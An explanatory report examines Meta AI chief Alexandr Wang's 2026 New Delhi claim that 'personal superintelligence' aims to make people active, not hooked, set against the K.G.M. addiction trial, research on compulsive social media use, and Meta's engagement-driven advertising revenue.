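# Alexandr Wang's answer to the charge that Meta wants people hooked on screens

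## What did Alexandr Wang say in New Delhi?

Alexandr Wang is the chief AI officer of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 19 February 2026, in a short keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he addressed the long-standing suspicion that Meta wants people hooked on their screens. Wang said he understood the worry. He argued that Meta's main AI project, which the company calls "personal superintelligence", had the opposite aim, and he asked doubters to judge Meta by its incentives rather than by what it says.

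### Wang and his job at Meta

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, a government laboratory town, as the son of two physicists. In 2016, as a 19-year-old MIT student, he founded Scale AI, which prepares the data used to train other companies' models. This account comes from Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*; Paoli (2025) also names a cofounder, Lucy Guo.

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, began asking for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how he spoke with Wang by phone, and how Wang followed up two days later with a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. The memo's first principle was that a small number of very good people matters more than a large staff. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired Wang as part of the deal. Fortune (2025) called it the world's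 most expensive "acqui-hire", an investment made largely to get the person, and reported that Meta received 49% of Scale in non-voting shares.

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg told staff about a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which took in the company's model builders, AI product teams and research group. Wang leads it, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, joined to run AI products and applied research alongside him. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, pointed out that Meta had put someone who is not a computer scientist in charge of many skilled AI scientists. According to Observer's *Meta’s Controversial A.I. Chief Alexandr Wang Outlines His Superintelligence Playbook* (2026), Yann LeCun, who guided Meta's AI strategy for more than a decade and left in November 2025, called Wang "young" and "inexperienced"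 in an interview. Wang still held the post in October 2026, a month after Meta launched Muse, its personal agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for one person as well as answering questions).

So in New Delhi Wang was describing products that he runs. But Zuckerberg's memo did not put him in charge of the Facebook and Instagram feeds or their advertising, and most people mean the feeds when they say that Meta wants them hooked.

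### Personal superintelligence

"Superintelligence" has no agreed definition. Goldman says it usually means an intelligence far beyond human intelligence in virtually every domain, from scientific creativity to social skills. Zuckerberg added the word "personal" in his June memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed in full. He wrote that Meta would build "personal superintelligence for everyone", but explained very little about what using it would be like. Most of the memo is a list of recruits, followed by reasons Meta could win: a business rich enough to pay for the computing power, long experience with products that reach billions of people, and a lead in smart glasses.

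Zuckerberg gave the explanation a month later in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that everyone would have an AI that helps them reach their goals, make things, have adventures, be a better friend and grow into the person they want to be. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a dole. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and "more time creating and connecting", and he expected glasses that see and hear what the wearer does to become the main computing device.

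In that letter, Zuckerberg contrasted his product with the danger of AI that replaces people, and did not mention screen habits. In New Delhi, Wang contrasted the same product with passive staring, a promise that appears in neither the memo nor the letter. It isn't obvious that the two documents are consistent with each other on this. Glasses that interact with their owner "throughout the day" might well end the staring at a phone while increasing the hours a person spends with a Meta product.

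### Engagement and compulsive use

Arguments about whether a product hooks people tend to run together two things that need separate names.

Engagement is measured use, such as minutes spent, visits, clicks and how often people come back. A company can read it from its own logs. Compulsive use is use that continues against a person's own considered wish to stop or cut down, whether or not it amounts to a clinical addiction. Logs don't show it directly, because it depends on what the person wants as well as what they do. Lawyers were using the phrase in a Los Angeles courtroom the same week Wang spoke. Najib, Schulze and colleagues (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg takes the stand in landmark trial*, report the plaintiffs' argument that Meta and YouTube knowingly built features that encouraged "compulsive use" among the young.

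High engagement and compulsive use don't always occur together. Someone who spends four hours of a Sunday planning a wedding with an AI assistant, and is delighted with the result, is highly engaged but not acting compulsively. Someone who opens an app for only twenty minutes every night, after resolving each morning not to, fits the definition of compulsive use. "Hooked" ordinarily means something like the second case, so session length alone doesn't show whether a product hooks people.

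### The summit and the speech

The summit ran from 16 to 20 February, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. Heads of state, policymakers and technology executives attended. Nolan reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that parts of it felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, inaugurated the summit on the day Wang spoke (PMINDIA, 2026).

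The fullest record of the keynote is Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the whole speech, which ran to 1,587 words in a little over nine and a half minutes. It is garbled in places. Where Wang explained that a model able to outline tumours in the brain can also outline leaves for farmers, the transcript twice has the brain detecting the tumours. The central wording is still fairly secure. The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026), a cleaner transcript, closely matches it on the examples and on the sentence about getting people hooked. The sentences that come straight after can be checked against same-day press reports. Benzinga (2026) has both "the opposite" and "take us at our incentives", and Business Today (2026) has "the whole point" and the line about people hiring Meta for the job.

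Wang spent the first half of the speech on what people in India already do with Meta's AI. Creators use it to translate reels, Instagram's short videos, into the viewer's language. Small businesses set up WhatsApp agents to talk to customers. Researchers at Ashoka University used a Meta image model to mark tumours on scans faster. Wang said people from big technology companies make "grand but vague assertions" about AI, and he offered these examples as evidence that Meta did not have to. He said new models would arrive within a couple of months, "deeply integrated" with Meta's products.

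Wang then described a future "personal superintelligence", which he called "AI that knows you, your goals, your interests" and that helps with whatever a person is trying to do. Everyone is busy, he said, and would do more with more "time and headspace". In his examples, the AI helps someone who wants to be healthier follow a plan for diet, exercise and sleep. For someone putting on an event, it tracks progress, contacts venues, arranges the invitations and brings up things the organiser had not considered. It gives someone who loves fishing, painting or travel more time for it, and advice when they need it. Wang said the AI might also help someone "show up as a better friend", and would be "an extension of you so you can be you more".

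None of these examples calls for superhuman intelligence, since a capable human assistant with enough time could do all of it. In Wang's account, the AI earns the name because of how much it knows about one person and whose goals it works towards. This makes his claim easier to examine than it first looks, because people can ask whether Meta's assistants behave as he described without waiting for a machine that outthinks humanity.

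Wang then acknowledged that some people would suspect Meta and its peers of trying to "get you hooked and leave you passively staring at screens". He continued, "But the whole point of personal superintelligence is the opposite." He said it was about helping people to be more active in their lives, pursue their goals and deepen their relationships. His entire discussion of the subject, including the worry and his answer, was 54 words long, or about twenty seconds at the speed Digital Watch measured.

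Wang then turned to a different doubt. He expected people to be sceptical when he said that Meta would do this work "responsibly". He said they did not have to take the company's word for it and could instead "take us at our incentives".

### How the quotation changed in the press

Benzinga's report of the admission is shorter than what Wang said. In its version, the worry is that Meta wants to "get you hooked and leave you on screens". Both transcripts and Observer have "passively staring at screens" instead.

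The two lost words change what "the opposite" promises. Without them, the worry is about being on screens at all, so a reader of Benzinga's version could fairly conclude that Meta's AI chief had promised less time on screens. If the worry is about passive staring, though, the opposite is activity, and a person can be active with a phone in hand for most of the day. Benzinga also described the AI as freeing up time for meaningful activities "offline". That is a natural gloss, since fishing is offline, but the word does not appear in the transcript.

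FinTech BizNews' *Our Vision Is Personal Superintelligence* (2026) went further and presented as a direct quotation a sentence about trust, transparency and governance moving "as fast as the models themselves". The transcript has only a plainer remark that governance has to keep pace as the models improve. The transcripts are therefore a better source for Wang's exact words.

### Purpose, incentives and transparency

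Wang made three claims in quick succession, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Wang claimed that the purpose of personal superintelligence is to make people more active. He was stating an intention for models that Meta had not yet released. He runs the division, so he was well placed to know the intention, but a sincere intention settles little about how a product turns out. His answer also dealt with only one of the two fears he had named, that people would stare passively, and not with the fear that they would get hooked. People can get hooked on things that keep them busy, such as slot machines. An assistant that always offers another suggestion could keep its user typing, planning and deciding long after they wanted to stop. Wang may have meant to rule this out too, but he didn't say so.

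Wang's incentive argument is that a personal AI will know its user intimately, so people will not "hire" Meta for the job unless Meta does it responsibly. The AI has to work as Meta describes, be as safe and secure as people need, and help them in their lives. If it fails, "people simply won't use it", and Meta will lose customers, public trust and ground to its competitors. Wang implied that these losses would be real because the field is competitive. The argument is attractive because people can accept it without trusting Meta's goodwill. Whether it works depends on matters Wang did not address, such as whether people would notice the failure and how easily they could leave.

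In both the transcript and Benzinga's report, "Take us at our incentives" answers the doubt about responsible work. It comes so soon after the remark about screens that a listener could take it as Wang's proof that Meta does not want people hooked. Only one of its conditions, that the AI must help people in their lives, relates to the earlier worry. The penalty for failing it is that people stop using the product, which doesn't happen while they are hooked.

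Zuckerberg later took up the same reasoning. In Meta's letter *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he wrote that people will not adopt agents they do not trust with sensitive details and tasks, and that they will not trust agents that act against their interests. He defined alignment, the field's word for making an AI pursue the goals it should, as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". That is a stronger commitment than Wang's, because Zuckerberg acknowledges that a person's goals and the company's might differ and says which should take priority. The letter also makes the incentive argument a settled company position, whereas in February it could have been taken as one executive's remark in a speech.

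Wang presented transparency as a result of the incentives: "That's why we're transparent about our models." He said Meta publishes evaluation benchmarks, data and model cards, which set out a model's intended use, test results and known limits, and was looking at ways to share more. Before releasing a model, he said, Meta assesses the risks, runs large-scale evaluations, has testers attack the system to find its faults (red teaming) and trains the model further to correct them. After release, Meta can "monitor aggregate trends in how people use AI in our apps", which helps it spot risks and improve the models.

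This is the easiest of the three claims for an outsider to check, at least in part, because anyone can see whether a model card exists. A model card may not reveal anything about compulsive use, however. The monitoring is more relevant, since compulsive use would begin to show in patterns of use over weeks. But Wang described the monitoring as something Meta does for itself, and he did not offer to publish the findings. Nolan reports that leading AI companies, which she does not name, agreed at the summit to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. The stated purpose was to help policymakers and researchers understand AI's effect on jobs, skills and productivity, so a company could keep the pledge without disclosing anything about users who wish they could stop.

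After the passage on transparency, Wang asked governments for "bold national AI strategies" and warned them against "patchworks of inconsistent regulations". He made this appeal for lighter and more uniform regulation within a minute or so of telling a room full of policymakers that competition would punish Meta for careless work, though he did not argue outright that market pressure makes rules unnecessary.

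### What Wang left out

The word "engagement" does not appear in the transcript, and Wang did not discuss how Meta makes money. Advertising came up once, early on, when he praised AI tools that help small businesses make ads and reach customers more efficiently. Advertising on Meta's platforms brings in nearly all of its revenue, as Fortune (2025) noted in an article on Zuckerberg's July letter. The article also observed that the letter's vision fits well with the consumer products Meta has always built, which keep people engaged and sell more ads.

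Wang told his listeners to judge Meta by its incentives, but he described only the ones that favour his case. That request makes the omission matter more than most. It is still weak evidence of bad faith, because a keynote of under ten minutes leaves out most things.

He also made no measurable commitment on Meta's behalf. He did not name a measure of screen time, a limit on it or a default setting that would help people stop. He did not say that Meta would ask users whether they were spending their time as they wished. Without such a commitment, "the opposite" cannot be measured, and Meta could call either rising or falling use of its assistants a success.

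Wang also did not mention young people, apart from a classmate in Los Alamos who made balls of plasma in a garage, although they were at the centre of the dispute then in the news. Digital Watch lists the keynote for 14:00 to 14:15 in New Delhi on 19 February, which was half past midnight in Los Angeles. Zuckerberg had spent 18 February on the witness stand there, in what ABA Journal's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies in first social media addiction trial* (2026) describes as the first trial to connect teenage mental health problems with social media. Observer, reporting the speech the same day, took Wang's line about getting people hooked as an "apparent nod" to such criticism. The timing makes that a reasonable guess, but Wang did not mention the case, and the criticism is much older than the trial, so he could have written the line without the trial in mind.

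## Why did people suspect Meta of wanting them hooked?

People suspected Meta of wanting them hooked mainly because Facebook and Instagram give users no natural place to stop, and because Meta's managers had for years set goals for how much time people should spend there. A Los Angeles jury was hearing evidence about both in the week of Wang's keynote in New Delhi. The verdict came five weeks later, so his listeners could have known about the allegations and some of the documents, but not the outcome.

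### The case of K.G.M.

K.G.M., whom her lawyers call Kaley, is from Chico, California, and was 20 at the time of the trial. She was still a minor when she sued Meta, YouTube's owner Google, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began. She started using YouTube at six. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) gives 11 as the age she joined Instagram, Najib and colleagues give ten, and Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) gives nine. All three ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13.

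Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, told jurors that on her heaviest day she spent 16 hours on Instagram. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she couldn't concentrate in class because she wanted to get back to her feeds. She said she withdrew from friends and family and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's looks.

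Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than the content because Section 230 of a 1996 US law shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. The lawyers argued that it does not cover how a company builds its product. They named infinite scroll, videos that play automatically, constant notifications and beauty filters, which Lanier's team together called a "digital casino". Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the moments at which a person might decide to stop, and notifications bring back someone who has stopped. Beauty filters differ because they affect how a girl sees her face more than how long she stays on the app.

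The case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. About 2,000 similar lawsuits from parents and school districts were pending.

### Meta's goals for time spent

Zuckerberg testified for nearly eight hours on 18 February. Lanier showed the jury an email in which Zuckerberg had set a goal of raising the time people spent on Meta's apps by 12%. Zuckerberg agreed that the company used to have such goals and said "we changed that".

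Najib and colleagues date the email to 2016 and say the increase was meant to take three years. Fortune (2026) dates it to 2015, as does Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial*, which adds that the target was for teenagers. Reuters' *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026) describes emails from 2014 and 2015 that set goals in double-digit percentages. 2015 is therefore the better-supported date. An email written late that year about plans for 2016 onwards would explain the disagreement, but that is only a guess.

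The date matters because Lanier was accusing Zuckerberg of misleading Congress. Reuters says Zuckerberg made the disputed statement at a hearing in 2024, but the words Lanier read out are older. A complaint that US states filed against Meta in 2023, republished by HackerNoon, quotes Zuckerberg telling Congress on 25 March 2021 that he did not give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend". An email from 2015 doesn't contradict that if Meta had dropped the goals by 2021.

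The documents only partly support Zuckerberg's account. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that a 2016 email described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". States suing Meta later put the email before a judge in Oakland. Most of the documents in Los Angeles that focused on time dated from 2017 or 2018, which fits his account. But California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* also reports a 2022 performance review in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

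Lanier also presented "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose 15%, from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes these figures as goals, while Daily Journal describes them as projections. A forecast and a target can look the same in a planning document. Mosseri's performance review is harder to explain away, because reviews show what a company counts as good work. It looks as though Meta did stop giving teams explicit time targets, as Zuckerberg said, but still treated time as a sign of success, which may be enough to lead employees to pursue it without a target.

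Zuckerberg said time is a "proxy" for value because people do more of what is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people also do more of what they are addicted to. Several reports quote him as answering, "I'm not sure what to say to that", and then denying that it applied here. Daily Journal has a fuller version, in which Zuckerberg said in between, "I think that that can be true". The omitted words are important because, if both value and addiction increase the time people spend, a company that relies on time as a measure will count compulsive users as satisfied ones.

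Some of the most damaging documents concerned children. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, and a 2018 document advising that winning over teenagers meant bringing them in as "tweens". According to a memo that jurors also saw, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. Fortune (2026) reported in March that, in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he conceded that he had at first set employees goals for increasing teenagers' time. He objected to the word "addictive", which he said people sometimes use "colloquially".

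Meta researchers also surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users in 2018 and classed 55% as having mild "social media addiction" and 3.1% as having severe addiction, according to a summary of court filings by Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group that opposes Meta. The summary does not define "mild", so the 55% figure is hard to interpret, but even 3.1% of Facebook's users would be a very large number of people. The summary also quotes an internal researcher who wrote that the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to increase engagement and time spent.

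Kelly Stonelake worked at Meta for nearly 15 years and is now suing it for sex discrimination and retaliation. After Zuckerberg's testimony, she told a journalist that colleagues often framed growth goals as "maximizing engagement, opens per day, and time spent" (Bansal, 2026, *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*). Her lawsuit gives her a reason to speak ill of the company, but her account matches the documents.

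### The verdict and what followed

On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned Meta 70% of the liability, or $4.2 million. The vote was 10 to 2, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, and those ten jurors found that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users.

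A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was mainly about sexual predators reaching children on Instagram and Facebook, and about Meta misleading consumers on safety, so it is weaker evidence about compulsive use, though people often mention the two verdicts together. After a second phase, the New Mexico total rose to $942 million, which Meta is also challenging.

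Meta and Google asked the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn B. Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and Google appealed later that month. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told ABA Journal that the companies had some strong grounds and that the verdicts "might be reduced or wiped away entirely". The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

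A larger case ended in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to twenty-nine states after about a week of hearings in a federal court in Oakland. The judge approved the deal on 26 August (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). According to Fortune (2026), users under 18 in the participating states get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift, and cannot open the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta also agreed to curb infinite scroll and autoplay for them, which are among the features K.G.M.'s lawyers had attacked. However, the settlement is not a finding about what these features do, and it neither sets a precedent nor resolves the Los Angeles case.

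There has been no second verdict in Los Angeles. The next plaintiff, an 18-year-old from Mississippi known as K.D.B., settled with Meta during jury selection at the end of October, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* that Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

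### What a verdict about one user can establish

Before the verdict, Eric Goldman told Bansal that nobody disputed Meta had sought engagement. But K.G.M.'s lawyers had to prove more. The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her troubles and whether defective design had caused her distress.

Part of the jury's answer applies to many people besides the plaintiff. Millions had the same endless feed and notifications, and what Meta's executives knew about the risks does not change from one plaintiff to the next. But the finding on causation depended on her age, medical records, home and hours of use, so another jury could accept everything about the design and still decide that it did not harm the next plaintiff. The verdict gives no estimate of how many users are hooked. Because it concerns someone who started as a young child, it is also weak evidence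 about a person who first opened Instagram at 35.

Negligence doesn't mean that Meta *wanted* anyone hooked, because a company can fail to take reasonable care without intending the result. The punitive damages suggest something worse, since California permits them only for malice, oppression or fraud. But the state's definition of malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, which falls short of wishing them harm. Meta's old goals for time spent are more direct evidence of what it wanted than the verdict is. They show that it wanted more of people's time, and whether people welcomed this doesn't seem to have been part of the goal.

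### Meta's defence

Meta's lead lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told the Oakland court that there was "no dispute" that some users of its apps struggle. The company mainly argues about what causes those struggles. In K.G.M.'s case, its lawyers pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. They said she had turned to the apps to cope. Zuckerberg testified that research has not shown that social media worsens mental health, and Meta often cites a National Academies of Sciences review to that effect.

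Meta also points to a US government survey in which the share of 12- to 17-year-olds with a major depressive episode fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the apps for the whole trend in teenage depression, but a poor one to K.G.M., because a national average can improve while some users get worse, and 2021 was a pandemic year. The research is also mixed. Scientific American (2026) notes that some studies find an addictive effect roughly like gambling's, while others find that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it at all.

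Much of this defence is about depression, though, and a person can be hooked without being depressed. An internal Meta study shown at the trial is more relevant. Reuters reports that it found teenagers in difficult circumstances more often said they used Instagram habitually or unintentionally. Meta can cite this finding to support its view that the trouble starts at home, but it also suggests that teenagers with the most trouble at home find it hardest to put the app down.

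Mosseri, who testified the week before Zuckerberg, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use" and accepted only the second as a description of what happens to some people on Instagram. He has a point medically, because there is no agreed definition of social media addiction, and the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, includes gambling disorder but no equivalent for social media. Some psychologists reject the distinction, and Macquarie University's article likens Meta's defence to that of the tobacco companies. But the suspicion Wang described was about being hooked in the everyday sense, which needs no diagnosis, so Mosseri had conceded most of what an ordinary user would mean by the complaint.

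Zuckerberg's remaining defence was commercial. He said people misunderstand the business when they assume that Meta profits most by maximising the time they spend on its products. He also said that teenagers bring in less than 1% of its advertising revenue and that he cares about building something that lasts. He asked the jury why anyone who was having a bad time would "keep using the product", to which the obvious answer is compulsive use. The next day in New Delhi, Wang used much the same reasoning as Zuckerberg.

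Meta can also point to changes it has made, including time-management tools in 2018 and special accounts for teenagers in 2024. Kimberly Pallen, a trial lawyer who spoke to Bansal, thought these changes supported the argument that Meta had acted reasonably as concerns emerged. But in Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, accuses Zuckerberg and other executives of stopping Instagram from removing visible like counts and plastic-surgery filters.

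### How much adult use comes from self-control problems?

The trials were about children, but most of Meta's users are adults. The best evidence on adults comes from an experiment that the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published as "Digital Addiction" in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

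The economists randomly assigned two treatments. They paid one group $2.50 for each hour it cut from its use over three weeks. This tested whether use was habit-forming, because if scrolling today makes people scroll more tomorrow, use should stay lower after the payments stop. They gave another group a tool for setting daily limits on its own future use, but no money for using it. This tested self-control, since people who already spend exactly as much time as they wish have no reason to limit themselves.

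The paid group cut its use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks afterwards. People with the limit tool used the apps about 22 minutes (16%) less a day. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted an economic model to these results to estimate how much people would use the apps if their choices in the moment matched the ones they would make in advance. They concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

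The 31% estimate comes closer than anything in the trials to measuring compulsive use in the ordinary sense, because it compares what people do with what they want to do. But it depends on the model's assumptions, and different ones would change it. The participants were volunteers who had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the study took place in 2020 during the pandemic, and it included services that Meta does not own. Still, even a much lower figure would mean that a good deal of the time Meta counts is time its users would rather not spend on its apps. By the same estimate, people would choose the other 69% of their social media use even with perfect self-control, which is roughly what Zuckerberg meant by value.

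### The debate in India

When Wang gave his keynote in India about Meta's next product, some Indian policymakers were already considering whether to keep children off its existing ones. The government's Economic Survey for 2025–26, which went to Parliament three weeks before the keynote, treated digital addiction as a growing problem among young people and recommended age-based limits on access to social media. The states of Goa and Andhra Pradesh were looking at restrictions like Australia's, which bar under-16s from social media platforms.

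## How does Meta make money from attention, and where does AI come in?

Meta earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising in its apps, so its income depends heavily on how much time people spend there. AI already increases that income. Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each person sees in a feed, keep people watching for longer, and better targeting lets Meta charge more for each ad. Advertising was also paying for Wang's division when he asked his audience to judge Meta by its incentives.

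### From minutes to revenue

Meta's advertising revenue is four numbers multiplied together:

people × minutes per person × ads per minute × price per ad

Instagram places ads between posts and videos, so the longer someone scrolls, the more places there are for ads. Meta sets the density of ads, which the industry calls ad load, and advertisers bid for the places in an auction.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, described the business in much the same way on the earnings call of 29 July 2026 (Meta, 2026). She named two main drivers of revenue. The first is Meta's "ability to deliver engaging experiences for our community", which covers how many people use its apps and for how long. The second is how effectively Meta makes money from that engagement, which covers ad load and ad prices.

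In its quarterly results, Meta reports growth in the total number of ads shown, which combines the first three numbers in the chain, and growth in the average price per ad. The results don't include minutes or ads per minute.

| Period | Advertising revenue | Daily users at end of period | Ads shown, change on year | Price per ad, change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $196.2 billion | 3.58 billion | +12% | +9% |
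| First quarter 2026 | $55.0 billion | 3.56 billion | +19% | +12% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $59.4 billion | 3.60 billion | +14% | +12% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $63.1 billion | 3.64 billion | +10% | +14% |

A daily user here is anyone who opens at least one of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp that day. Meta's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $181.7 billion, the sum of the half-year figure in Meta (2026) and the third-quarter figure in Meta (2026). That was 29% more than in the same months of 2025, and all but about $4 billion came from ads.

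The last two columns account for nearly all the growth in advertising revenue. For 2025, Meta reported 12% more ads at a 9% higher price. These increases compound to 22%, the growth in advertising revenue that PPC Land (2026) gives for the year. For each quarter of 2026, the same calculation comes within about a percentage point of the growth in advertising revenue.

The number of ads has grown much faster than the number of people. Meta (2026) reported 19% more ads but only 4% more daily users in the first quarter of 2026, so the average user saw roughly 14% more ads than a year before. In the third quarter, daily users were up 3%, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), and the rise in ads per person had slowed to about 7%. Some of the extra ads came from people spending more time and some from Meta showing more ads per minute. Meta has also opened new places for ads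 on Threads, its rival to X, and on WhatsApp. Li credited users, engagement and ad load together without giving the share of each, so we can't tell from the ad figures alone how much more time people are spending. The best source for that is what Meta tells investors about time spent.

### How recommender systems add minutes

A feed's recommender system uses a person's past behavior to predict which posts they are most likely to watch, share or linger over, and puts those first. Meta has been improving these predictions with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model now records the topic, tone and other features of every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels. The ranking software then matches those features against a longer and more detailed viewing history than before.

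Meta has reported gains in time spent or views for every quarter since mid-2025. On 30 July 2025, the day he published his letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with 5% more time on Facebook and 6% more on Instagram that quarter, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). On its earnings call of 29 October 2025, Meta (2025) again credited better recommendations, this time with 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company review published in January, reported that in the last quarter of 2025 time on Threads rose 20% and views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook rose 7%.

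Wang gave his keynote in the following quarter. MarketBeat reports the figures Li gave on the call for that quarter: changes in ranking raised time spent on Reels by 10%, and total video time on Facebook rose by more than 8%, the largest quarter-to-quarter gain in four years. Zuckerberg said on the same call that video was driving "all-time high engagement" on both apps, according to a transcript from Meta (2026). In July, Li said time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits over the year, largely because of better recommendations. Meta reported double-digit growth in time per Instagram user again on 21 October, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the third-quarter call.

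These percentages can't simply be added up, because some are the effect Meta attributes to a change in ranking, while others are year-over-year changes that include the effects of everything else that happened in between. Meta also chooses which figures to announce. Individual gains can be tiny, and Li said the largest single improvement ever made to the ranking of Reels had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Still, the direction has not changed in six quarters, and much of the growth has been in video, which is about as close as Meta's products come to the passive staring Wang described.

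Li presented the extra time as a sign of better videos. In July she called reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". That argument has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's claim in court that time is a proxy for value.

Some of the new work could help people get the feed they want. Instagram users can now adjust their recommendations by writing instructions in ordinary language, and Facebook has a similar tool. Zuckerberg told investors that language models help Meta better understand people's goals when they use the apps. Li told investors that over 80% of those who engage with the Facebook tool are retained, which is a measure of return visits, but she gave no figure for how many users were happier with their feeds.

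Wang's own division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, now also supplies models for the feeds. Li said Meta had begun using the division's Muse models to classify and summarise videos for the recommender systems. Zuckerberg expected the Muse image and video generators to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what people can find in the apps. heise online's *Meta's new elite AI team to make feed algorithms even more effective* describes a separate research group within Meta's recommendations department whose goal is to increase the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. Because personal superintelligence and the feeds shared models by July, it is harder than it was in February to treat them as separate businesses, or to say that Wang's AI is there to do the opposite of what the feeds do.

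### How targeting raises the price

Advertisers mostly want people to act after seeing an ad, such as by buying something or signing up, which the industry calls a conversion. If Meta gets better at picking the people who will buy, the same number of ads produces more sales, and advertisers can afford to bid more for each ad. The price per ad can therefore rise even if people spend no more time in the app.

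For the last quarter of 2025, Meta said that doubling the computing power used to train its main ad-ranking model, together with a redesign, had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% and conversions on Instagram by more than 1%. In July 2026, it reported much larger gains of 8.3% for clicks and 15.7% for conversions on Facebook. AI also makes ads. By the end of 2025, Meta's tools for generating video ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year.

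It is unclear how much of the price increase comes from AI. Li attributed the 12% rise in the second quarter to better-performing ads, a stronger economy than a year earlier and favourable exchange rates, but did not say how much each contributed. According to PPC Land, prices rose 20% in the US and Canada but only 1% in Asia-Pacific. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) notes that Meta again credited AI in the third quarter but did not say how much of the extra revenue came from AI.

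Keeping people on the platform longer creates more places for ads and also improves the information Meta uses to target those ads, according to PPC Land's (2026) article on the first-quarter results. Each video someone finishes or skips helps Meta predict what they might buy. Meta is now developing single models to choose both the posts and the ads. If an assistant took people away from the feed, Meta would therefore lose ad space, and it would also lose some of this information unless the assistant could supply its own.

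### Using conversations with Meta AI for ads

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they see. Meta (2025) announced the change in October, when more than a billion people a month were using Meta AI, its chatbot. The policy covers typed and spoken conversations. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The conversations add to the information Meta gets about each user from likes, comments and shared posts (heise online, *Meta integrates AI chats into recommendations on Facebook and Instagram*, 2025).

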